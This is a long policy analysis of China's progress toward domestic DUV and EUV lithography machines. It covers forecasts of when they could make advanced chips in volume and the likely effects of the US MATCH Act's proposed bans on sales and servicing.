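| Light source | Reported power | Exposure time per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, current machines | 600 W | about 14 seconds |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 W | about 80 seconds |
| Langdao Silex, as claimed | 15 W | about 9 minutes |
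| Langdao Silex, after a collector | about 5 W | about 27 minutes |

The table makes the Chinese sources look better than they are because its times are calculated as if the rest of the machine were as good as ASML's. Slightly poorer mirrors could more than double these times. The Harbin figure may also need a deduction for losses in the collector.

Lin Nan, who used to work on light sources at ASML, leads a third group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. His team fires a solid-state laser at tin, whereas ASML uses a carbon dioxide laser from Trumpf. This could spare China the need to copy Trumpf's laser. In March 2025 the team reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the 5.5% that a commercial source needs, according to zhangxinyue (2025). At 3.42%, a source would need about 1.6 times as much laser power for the same output. Lin's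 team thinks its method could eventually approach 6%.

The newest announcement is from the Shenzhen start-up EUVIC Optics, which raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) in November 2026, mainly from the Singapore fund Vertex Ventures, according to iXBT.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). EUVIC also uses solid-state lasers. It makes its collector from an array of small mirrors instead of one large one, which should be cheaper and easier to manufacture, and has widened the nozzles that release the tin so that they clog less often. TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese* describes the prototype as a tabletop device.

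EUVIC's founder, Zhai Tianqi, says the prototype is already suitable for finding defects in chips and developing photoresists. Both uses suit a weak source because neither requires exposing hundreds of wafers an hour. The prototype could also help Chinese photoresist makers, which need EUV light to test their products and cannot get it from an ASML machine in China.

Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a very different light source, which would use a particle accelerator. Electrons emit light when magnets bend their path. Normally the light waves from different electrons are out of step, so the total power grows in proportion to the number of electrons, N. If the electrons travel in bunches much shorter than the wavelength of the light, the waves reinforce one another and the power grows with N². A bunch of 1,000 electrons could then emit up to 1,000 times as much light as it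 would if the waves were out of step.

The Tsinghua method, called steady-state microbunching (SSMB), aims to keep such bunches circulating in a ring. To produce EUV light, each bunch would have to stay only a few nanometres long on every turn. If it worked, SSMB could provide high power without tin debris. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around (32 to 48 metres across), which is acceptable for a fixed installation. Tom's Hardware still calls SSMB an academic project. A factory would also need the mirrors, stages and masks of an ordinary EUV machine.

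### China's gains in other equipment

Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. The government's target had been 30%.

| Type of equipment | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
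|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

Even the 18% overstates China's position in advanced lithography, because most of those machines are for older chips or for packaging. Packaging machines can be useful for AI because they can print an interposer's coarse wiring, but they cannot print the logic dies.

Naura, China's largest equipment maker, has also begun developing lithography machines. It ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, ahead of the American company KLA. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan, more than four times its revenue in all of 2020.

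Multipatterning probably contributed to this growth, because it requires factories to buy more etching and deposition machines for the same number of wafers. These machines are also easier to introduce one at a time, because a new etcher mostly has to do its own step well, while a new lithography machine has to align its patterns with those from ASML machines on neighbouring layers.

Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. They can meet much of that quota with etching and deposition machines while still importing lithography machines. The investment research firm Bernstein expects domestic suppliers' share of the whole market to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Bernstein must be defining the market differently from the industry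 association, whose figure for 2025 is already above 28%.

Materials have not kept pace with machines. Even a factory full of Chinese immersion machines would for now depend on imported photoresist.

### Are the announcements mainly for show?

CSIS argues that people outside China should treat announcements of lithography breakthroughs with caution. Local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention and money, so they have a reason to exaggerate. National leaders can then use the same news to suggest that export controls are failing.

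The main example is Xizhi, a machine that Hangzhou's city government announced in 2025. Xizhi draws patterns directly on the wafer with an electron beam, and officials claimed that it can draw lines 8 nm wide. That is finer than an ordinary EUV machine can print, but the beam has to draw the pattern point by point. Xizhi is therefore far too slow for mass production, although it is useful for research and for making masks. Chinese media nevertheless presented it as a way to make chips without ASML's machines.

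Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect similar motives behind the Langdao announcement. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade the US and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-backed projects to show results and the funding a prototype can attract. Ahn adds that a Korean company, Esol, has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, and that this means little for commercial chip production.

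This explanation fits the start-ups fairly well. Langdao exhibited a machine without turning it on and published figures that nobody else has checked, and EUVIC described its prototype while announcing a funding round. Both may have made real technical progress, but they also benefit from making it sound important.

A desire for publicity is a less convincing explanation for the Shenzhen project, whose staff work under false names, or for Aishengna, which has no website. CSIS was writing before either story came out. A government that wanted publicity could have shown off the machines itself. Someone may still have leaked the news deliberately, and the state newspaper Global Times quickly cited the Aishengna report as proof that Western "blockades" do not work. But an organisation that only wanted attention would have little reason to spend years recruiting ASML engineers in secret.

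The evidence is strongest for the immersion machines, if DIGITIMES is right that five have reached customers. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT can now find out how well they work. But a delivery is weaker evidence of quality in China than elsewhere, because Chinese factories have to meet the domestic equipment quota and may accept a poor machine to do so. A repeat order from a factory that could have bought an NXT:1980i instead would be much stronger evidence.

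## When could Chinese lithography machines make advanced chips in volume?

Chinese factories will probably be making 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese immersion machines by the early or mid-2030s. Chinese EUV machines will probably not make 5 nm chips in volume until the late 2030s or later. Some published dates are much earlier, including a government target of 2028, but most are for a prototype to make its first chips.

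### Four milestones

An EUV machine passes four milestones on the way to mattering:

- It makes light. China's Shenzhen prototype did this in early 2025.
- It makes a working chip. A slow machine that needs constant attention can manage this, because nobody has to sell the chip at a profit.
- A factory uses it for regular commercial production, which takes good overlay, high throughput and few breakdowns.
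- Factories have enough of the machines to change how many advanced chips the country makes.

ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial production. Its light sources were still very weak in 2012, when those in its early prototypes delivered at most 11 watts during exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. By late 2026, 314 EUV machines were running worldwide, according to documents described in 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

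News reports often confuse making working chips with starting mass production. The Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah gives 2028 as the government's target for working chips from the Shenzhen prototype, but The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports an ambition to start mass production that year.

### What are people predicting?

People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that 2030 is a more realistic date for its first working chips. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said he expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to manufacture many of them. He also says ASML needed five to seven years to get from a machine that worked in the laboratory to mass production in a factory. If China takes as long from 2030, it would reach mass production in 2035–2037.

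Patel is more confident about DUV. He thinks China will "for sure" have a fully domestic DUV machine by 2030 and could perhaps build about 100 a year, although he calls that number a shot in the dark.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He repeated this much-quoted estimate in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Both statements are about how far China's chips trail the leaders. If Fouquet had meant the time left until China has its own EUV machine, the number should have fallen by about two years between the two statements.

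Frank Rohmund, who leads Zeiss's semiconductor division, called it a "reasonable assumption" that China will need another 15 years to develop EUV machines, Kyriasoglou and Engle report in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. The same article cites analysts at the bank UBS, who expect it to take at least a decade. Neither estimate comes with a definition of what would count as success.

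Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. Experts Jo interviewed in October, after Langdao Silex showed its light source, still doubted that China could develop a viable machine in that time.

| Forecast for Chinese EUV | Milestone | Date |
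|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | First working chip | 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | First working chip | 2030 |
| Patel | Working machines, but few of them | 2030 |
| UBS | Domestic EUV, not defined further | 2036 or later |
| Ahn | High-volume manufacturing | Probably after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial production at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |
| Rohmund | EUV machines, not defined further | About 2041 |

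The forecasts disagree much less once they are sorted this way, because China could make a working EUV chip in 2030 and still have no commercial EUV production in 2036.

ASML and Zeiss have an incentive to say China is far behind because they want to reassure investors, but they also know better than anyone how hard the machines are to build. Fouquet told investors in October 2026 that losing access to ASML's machines would give China "a lot more motivation", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*. ASML also has an interest in making that argument, because it wants to keep selling DUV machines in China.

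Forecasting platforms have the same problem with definitions. Metaculus asks when China will manufacture a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might count, many years before commercial machines arrive. It finds the RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions similarly sensitive to wording. A 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a different milestone, asking seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry.

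### The base-rate forecast

AI Futures Project and The Substrate, an online publication (not the X-ray lithography company Substrate), wrote a 2026 forecast of when Chinese immersion machines will be in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, and Chinese EUV machines at 5 nm or below. It is the most careful public forecast because it defines both milestones and shows where its dates come from.

The forecast starts from a base rate, meaning how long the same task took before. It calculates this in two ways.

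The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and gives China the same amount of time. For EUV, the clock starts with the EUV LLC consortium in 1997 and stops when TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020:

2020 − 1997 = 23 years

China's own starting date is debatable. The government made EUV a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, but serious commercial work began around 2021, after Huawei lost access to TSMC. The two dates give the two ends of the range:

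2015 + 23 = 2038

2021 + 23 = 2044

The product method instead finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's newest one. For immersion DUV, AI Futures Project matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML released the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018. ASML and its customers therefore needed 8 or 11 years from that point:

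2025 + 8 = 2033

2025 + 11 = 2036

The other two ranges are calculated the same way. For immersion DUV, the industry method adds 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, or 27 years to 2011, the year of its first 248 nm machine. For EUV, the product method matches the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production.

| Method | Immersion DUV at 7 nm | EUV at 5 nm |
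|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Product | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

AI Futures Project uses the middle of each range as its central estimate, about 2035 for immersion DUV and 2038 to 2041 for EUV. A Tom's Hardware headline gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. That is probably the latest date in the industry range, presented as a prediction.

### How much do the dates depend on the assumptions?

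Each end of these ranges comes from a different choice of dates, and other choices are just as easy to defend, so the ranges are not confidence intervals. The choice is most open to dispute for the Shenzhen prototype, because nobody outside the project knows how good it is.

| ASML's stage when it resembled China today | Years from there to 5 nm production | Implied date for China |
|---|---|---|
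| Full prototype of 2010 | 10 | 2035 |
| Demonstration machines of 2006–2008 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |
| ASML in 2004 | 16 | 2042 |
| First working prototype of 2001 | 19 | 2044 |

The 2004 row counts from 2026 and the others from 2025. The comparison with 2004 comes from a UBS note reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. AI Futures Project rejects the comparison with 2010 because the Shenzhen machine depends on foreign parts. Its objection seems right for a forecast of domestic machines, but engineers can still learn a lot from building a prototype with foreign parts.

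The EUV forecast also relies on only one precedent, ASML, which succeeded where Nikon and Canon failed. The base rate is therefore a rough guide to when China will succeed if it does, but it doesn't account for the chance that Chinese projects stall.

On the other hand, China is following a known path and can skip ASML's dead ends, which should save some years.

Another reason to think the base rate is too slow for immersion DUV is that ASML's progress partly followed its customers' needs. The NXT:1980Di was on sale in 2015, but TSMC's schedule did not reach 7 nm until 2018. SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on ASML machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has a customer waiting and a process to test against. The remaining obstacles are overlay, speed and reliability rather than resolution, since ASML's immersion machines had nearly reached the physical limit of resolution by 2007. SMIC has no such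 head start in EUV, because it has never run an EUV process.

### Espionage, recruitment, money and AI

China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, according to AI Futures Project, and ASML said in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent. Stolen files could help most with software and control systems, where a copy works as well as the original. They help less with mirrors, whose quality depends more on the maker's skill than on drawings.

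Recruitment probably matters more. The experts in CSET's survey rated skilled people about as important to China's equipment makers as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. SMIC is a precedent. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him, and AI Futures Project credits them with making SMIC a global competitor. Daily Sabah reports that the Changchun optics institute now offers lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000).

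But the ASML veterans in Shenzhen have probably already made their largest contribution by getting a prototype running. To improve the prototype's optics, the project needs people who know how Zeiss makes mirrors.

ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable. Chinese suppliers don't have that problem, because they know the government wants the machines and will fund them. AI Futures Project also thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year, compared with the tens a year that ASML sold at first.

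More money also pays for several attempts at once, so one failure matters less. It does much less to speed up steps that have to happen in order, such as building a mirror, installing it, exposing wafers and finding out what went wrong. CSIS also warns of a "rotten tail", in which projects with political backing keep receiving money after they have failed technically.

AI could help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and with simulations that replace some physical experiments. AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. A simple calculation shows why physical work limits it. Take the 12-year gap that leads to 2037, and suppose that half of it goes on building hardware and running wafers, which AI leaves unchanged. If AI halves the time for everything else, the total falls from 12 years to 9:

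6 + 6 / 2 = 9 years

The date then moves from 2037 to 2034. Even if AI eliminated the other work, the hardware would still take until 2031. The 50% share is a guess, and automated laboratories or better robots could also shorten the physical work. AI may also help ASML, which would make China's first commercial machine less competitive when it arrived but would not delay it.

### Weaker suppliers and reluctant factories

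Unlike Zeiss and Trumpf, many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have little experience of commercial production. If one supplier falls behind, it can delay the whole machine. Ahn adds that the mask, the resist and the pellicle (a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask) must all work with the machine. He says controlling particles and hydrogen inside the machine takes know-how accumulated over decades.

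Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to buy Chinese lithography machines. SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm machine in the early 2010s, then discontinued it for lack of interest. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs".

That reluctance has since weakened, because SMIC can no longer buy new ASML immersion machines for its advanced factories. But SMIC may help Chinese toolmakers less than TSMC helped ASML. SMIC's revenue was $8 billion in 2024, compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's engineers also have less experience working out which of many steps spoiled a wafer. Low yields make this harder, because defects caused by a new machine are difficult to distinguish from all the others. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring machines could also leave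 SMIC without the equipment to test EUV properly.

For immersion DUV, the advantages of following ASML probably outweigh these problems, so the earlier half of the 2032–2038 range looks more likely. The EUV timeline is harder to predict. China lacks good optics, experienced EUV customers and most of the materials, and there is no strong reason to expect it to develop EUV much faster than ASML did.

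### Did the July 2026 news change the forecast?

AI Futures Project published its forecast before the reports that Aishengna had started producing immersion machines. South Korea's industry minister called the news "shocking and faster than expected", according to The Korea Herald's *China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*.

It was only slightly faster than AI Futures Project had assumed. The forecast already expected Yuliangsheng to have a commercial machine in 2027, similar to the NXT:1950i that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, the product method gives:

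2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032

2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035

That is one year earlier than before, but the machine may not be as good as this estimate assumes. The Korea Herald says it has a single wafer stage, whereas ASML introduced its first machine with two in 2001. The Straits Times' source says it needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's competing models. If the machine is closer to ASML's first immersion machine, from 2004, the same method gives 2037–2040.

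Shim Dae-yong, a former vice president of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, expects it to take at least two to three years to find out whether the machine suits mass production. SK Hynix needed that long to get good yields after it adopted ASML's immersion machines, which already worked well elsewhere. Shim thinks early yields on advanced chips could be only 10–20%, while mass production usually requires 70% or more.

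If testing began with the July deliveries that DIGITIMES reported, regular production could start in 2028 or 2029, most likely with 28 nm chips. UBS similarly expects Chinese companies to mass-produce immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. Producing 7 nm chips would take longer because it relies on multipatterning, which needs much better overlay.

Prominent Chinese academics and industry executives propose a similar schedule in a *Science & Technology Review* article described by AI Futures Project. They suggest that by 2030 China should have a secure 28 nm production chain, stable 14 nm production and a 7 nm line on trial, all using domestic equipment. Even if China met this ambitious schedule, it would not have large-scale 7 nm production until the early 2030s. The July reports make the schedule easier to believe, but they do not support a date in the 2020s for large-scale production.

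### How many machines would be enough?

For immersion DUV, a useful test is the reported Chinese goal of 500,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. A Chinese machine as fast as ASML's 2007 model could support about 840 to 1,340 such wafers a month, by the estimate given earlier, so the number of machines needed would be:

500,000 / 1,340 ≈ 370

500,000 / 840 ≈ 600

Building the required number of machines would take 19 to 30 years at the 20 a year Aishengna plans for 2027, or about four to six years at the 100 a year Patel suggests for 2030. In practice, China needs fewer of its own machines because imported ones would do some of the work.

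Patel's figures allow a similar calculation for EUV. He measures output in gigawatts, the power that the finished chips and their data centres use. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm with 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million exposures. Other logic dies and the memory bring the total to about 2 million exposures.

He assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. (ASML specifies 220 an hour for its NXE:3800E. Patel does not explain the difference, but he says he is ignoring recent improvements, and production wafers may also need a higher dose of light.) One machine's yearly output is then:

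75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures

A gigawatt of chips a year therefore needs about 3.4 machines. An early Chinese machine would be slower and less reliable. If it ran at half that speed for 60% of the time, it would do a third as much work.

| AI chips made per year | Machines at Patel's rate | Machines a third as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 3.4 | 10 |
| 10 gigawatts | 34 | 101 |
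| 52 gigawatts (OpenAI's reported aim for 2030) | 176 | 528 |

China's first EUV chips would be made at 5 nm, so a gigawatt of them would do less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin chips. The number of EUV machines needed would also change, because a 5 nm wafer needs fewer EUV exposures but the same amount of computing takes more silicon.

Even so, ten poor EUV machines could make a substantial number of AI chips if China had the memory and packaging to go with them. China would need far more machines to catch up with the rest of the world. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网, and Patel expects about 700 in total by 2030. If China reached commercial production in 2038 and then expanded as quickly as ASML and its customers did after 2019, it would have about 300 machines by the mid-2040s.

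### What would change the forecast?

AI Futures Project recommends watching what chipmakers do with Chinese machines and paying little attention to announcements. For immersion DUV, the most informative event would be SMIC ordering many more Aishengna machines and using them on critical layers at 14 nm or below. If that happened by 2028, large-scale 7 nm production would become realistic around 2030 or 2031. If Aishengna missed its target of 20 machines in 2027, or its customers kept the machines on 28 nm lines, the mid-2030s would remain the better estimate.

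A working EUV chip in 2028, the government's target, would attract far more attention but should change the forecast less, because it would put China roughly on ASML's schedule. ASML took two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full prototype in 2010, and ten more to reach 5 nm production. At the same speed, a Chinese project would have a full prototype between 2027 and 2029 and commercial production between 2037 and 2039.

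A set of Chinese-made mirrors that lets the machine print wafers at a useful speed would be stronger evidence of faster progress in EUV. So would a light source that delivers 250 watts, the power ASML had when it began volume production, to the optics for weeks at a time. Several copies of the machine running in a chipmaker's factory would be even stronger evidence, because its builders would then be learning from production wafers.

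## Would banning sales and repair of older machines slow China?

A ban on selling immersion machines to China would slow the growth of its chip industry, but it would have little effect on AI chip production at first, because China already owns many more of these machines than its AI chips need. A ban on repairing them could do more damage, but nobody knows how soon, because no government has cut off a large fleet of immersion machines from its maker.

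The US Congress is considering both measures in the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but every lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

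### What is in the bill?

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced in April, contains two kinds of control.

One kind of restriction covers particular equipment and applies to all of China. It includes every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The NXT:1980i, which many Chinese factories can still buy with a Dutch licence, would therefore be subject to the same policy of denial as newer models. The policy would also cover parts and servicing. Foreign companies' factories in China would be exempt if they already exist when the act becomes law.

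The other kind covers particular factories. It would keep nearly all foreign chipmaking equipment, including dry lithography machines, out of any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips. The same limits would apply to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC, whatever the factory makes, according to the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Lawmakers want to stop these five companies from buying machines for older factories and later moving them to advanced ones, Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports.

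The same clause applies to China's own toolmakers. A Japanese supplier could not send parts to Aishengna or SMEE if those parts contained any American technology.

The United States would first ask its allies to adopt matching controls. If they did not, it would extend its own rules to their exports. US officials could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly or restrict what a foreign company may do with American components. ASML depends on Cymer's American light sources, so the second method would probably work even without Dutch cooperation.

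| Time after the act becomes law | What US officials must do under the original House text |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List the equipment and factories that the act covers |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on talks with allies |
| 150 days | Certify that allies have matched the controls, or extend US rules to them |
| 240 days | Latest date for the same step, if officials use a one-time waiver |
| 5 years | None: the act expires |

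ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would make the controls almost permanent because no future president could relax them alone. That claim is too strong for the original House text, which expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

### How has it changed since April?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act 36 to 8, according to The Lobby News' *MATCH Act*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures.

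Supporters moved to attach the bill, along with two others about AI chips, to the defence bill rather than wait for separate votes in the full House and Senate. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 12 November, the chairmen of three House committees called on Congress to go ahead (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

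The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that opposes the act and argues for leaving the decisions to President Trump. Eastland's sources say the text changed only minimally.

The change to the servicing rules matters a great deal. The original text required officials to refuse licences for servicing, but Eastland reports that toolmakers will now need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The effect on China would then depend on how many applications BIS approves, and its lenient record with SMIC suggests that it might approve many.

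The deadline for allies may have changed too. According to Amuse on X, the Senate version gives them 150 days with a possible 90 more, while the House version gives them a single period of 240 days. If the act becomes law in late December 2026, 150 days would end in late May 2027 and 240 days in late August.

### What do the machines need from ASML?

An immersion machine needs regular maintenance because its parts wear and its patterns are so fine that tiny changes spoil them. Its laser makes light by sending electric discharges through gas, and these discharges gradually erode the electrodes. The ultraviolet light slowly damages the lenses and their coatings. The surface that holds the wafer wears unevenly, which bends the wafer slightly and shifts part of the pattern. Bubbles or particles in the water under the lens cause defects.

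Multipatterning adds to the wear because the machine makes more exposures for each finished wafer, as VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* points out. Multipatterning also leaves less room for overlay errors.

A factory's own engineers can do some of the maintenance. They measure overlay on finished layers and adjust the machine to cancel a steady shift or stretch in the pattern, and they can clean the machine and replace simple parts. An irregular error from a worn surface is much harder to cancel, and a factory cannot make its own lens elements or rewrite ASML's control software. The House text's definition of servicing covers all of this work, including calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

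There is some evidence that Chinese owners of ASML's machines still depend on the company. The clearest example is TrendForce's account of owners who took DUV machines apart to copy them and then had to ask ASML for help. But Chinese engineers are learning, and the graduates and former ASML engineers at the Shenzhen EUV project could train others.

A servicing ban could also push more of ASML's employees towards Chinese companies. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein thinks Aishengna would probably take over the abandoned machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

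The closest thing to a test is the US restriction on American toolmakers, which dates from October 2022. It prohibits KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may continue, as ChinaTalk notes. Since the restriction began, SMIC has brought its denser N+3 process into mass production, so the loss of American support did not stop it.

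This test is imperfect. BIS granted licences for some equipment, and Chinese companies make usable substitutes for many etching and deposition machines but not yet a proven one for the NXT:1980i. SMIC also had ASML's help with lithography throughout those four years.

Claims that Chinese yields would degrade within 12–18 months of a cut-off are guesses. The timing depends on how many spare parts Chinese factories have stored and how well their engineers can calibrate the machines, and the factories publish neither.

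Poor maintenance could also lower SMIC's yield without halting production. If defect density rose from 0.14 to 0.20 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 57% to 45%, and SMIC would need about 27% more wafers to make the same number of chips. That would be expensive, but possible if SMIC had enough working machines.

### How long could China's fleet last?

Chinese chipmakers have imported about 298 immersion machines of the NXT:1980i type or newer. By the earlier estimate, SMIC would need 36 to 57 machines to reach its reported target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. The number of machines left after a servicing ban would depend on how many broke down beyond repair each year:

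| Machines lost each year (assumed) | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 241 | 176 |
| 20% | 191 | 98 |
| 30% | 146 | 50 |

Even if China lost 20% of the machines every year, it would have enough left to meet SMIC's target when the act expired. At 30%, SMIC would need roughly all of the remaining machines, leaving none for memory or older chips.

Owners could keep some machines running by taking parts from others. This works well for parts that rarely fail, since a broken machine still contains many good ones. But some parts, such as laser electrodes, wear out in every machine at about the same rate, so China would have to make those itself or smuggle them.

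The table overstates how well China would do in one respect, because it counts a machine as either working or lost. Without proper maintenance, a machine would probably become slower and less accurate long before it stopped working, and advanced chips need the most accurate machines. The Chinese government might also have to take machines from one company and give them to another.

AI chips also need memory, whose makers would compete with logic chipmakers for the machines that still worked. VietTimes reports that CXMT began mass-producing its fifth-generation DRAM with immersion multipatterning in September 2026, and that CXMT's and YMTC's plans are especially vulnerable to the bill. A servicing ban might therefore hold back AI chip production by limiting the supply of memory, even if SMIC always had enough machines for logic.

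### What would a sales ban add?

China has recently imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines a year. Aishengna plans to build 20 machines in 2027. If each processes 131 wafers an hour, like ASML's 2007 model, the 20 together would process about as many wafers as ten 1980is, which handle 275 an hour each. A sales ban would therefore remove far more new capacity than Chinese production could replace at first.

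Most of the machines blocked by a ban would have gone to factories making memory or older chips. Hindustan Times says China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that output without new DUV machines. Supplies would also tighten outside China, including those of older memory chips, whose prices are already soaring.

For AI chips, the sales ban would matter later. China's reported goal of 500,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by 2030 would take an estimated 178 to 285 machines. Without new imports, China could get that many only by taking most of its existing machines away from other work.

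Chinese companies could also stock up before the ban took effect. At 90 machines a year, they would receive about 37 more in 150 days and 59 more in 240 days. A rush could raise those numbers, although the Dutch government could prevent one by refusing licences. To use the bill's waiver, officials must tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling.

### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban think immersion machines are the part of China's AI supply chain that the US and its allies can most easily cut off. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says allied suppliers have let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older machines and use them, with multipatterning, to make advanced logic chips. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, which estimated the size of China's fleet, also wants a complete ban on sales of immersion machines.

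A countrywide ban would be easier to enforce than the present rules, because any new 1980i in a Chinese-owned factory would be a violation, whatever chips it was used to make. This seems to be the strongest argument for the sales ban, given how little anyone knows about where the existing machines are being used.

The sponsors also want to help American companies, which lose Chinese business to foreign rivals that face looser rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told a Dutch newspaper that ASML will eventually lose the Chinese market anyway. He said Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out.

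Moolenaar may be right about the long run. But if large-scale production on Chinese immersion machines doesn't start until the early or mid-2030s, ASML could earn many billions of euros in China before then.

### Why do the Dutch object?

The Dutch government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass (Zhang).

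The Dutch trade minister says the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passes, according to Amuse on X. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The European Union has joined the Dutch in objecting.

Part of the dispute is about who decides which exports to allow. The Netherlands prefers to judge each export itself, while the bill would impose a deadline and a standard set in Washington. IO+ adds that Dutch critics resent the exemptions American companies receive. For example, the US government let Nvidia continue to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

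Amuse on X raises a more practical objection, that the bill could stop the president from accepting a useful compromise. Suppose the Dutch offered to stop servicing machines at several advanced factories immediately, and to let Washington verify this, in return for continued licences for older factories. That might slow advanced production sooner than a wider ban would, but under the bill the president could accept the offer only if it met the standard Congress had set. Three industry associations similarly warned Senate leaders in October that technical definitions become outdated once they are fixed in law.

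The other reason is money. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang. That share is the most it could lose. IO+ says the service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1–1.5 billion, and puts all Chinese sales at up to $9 billion.

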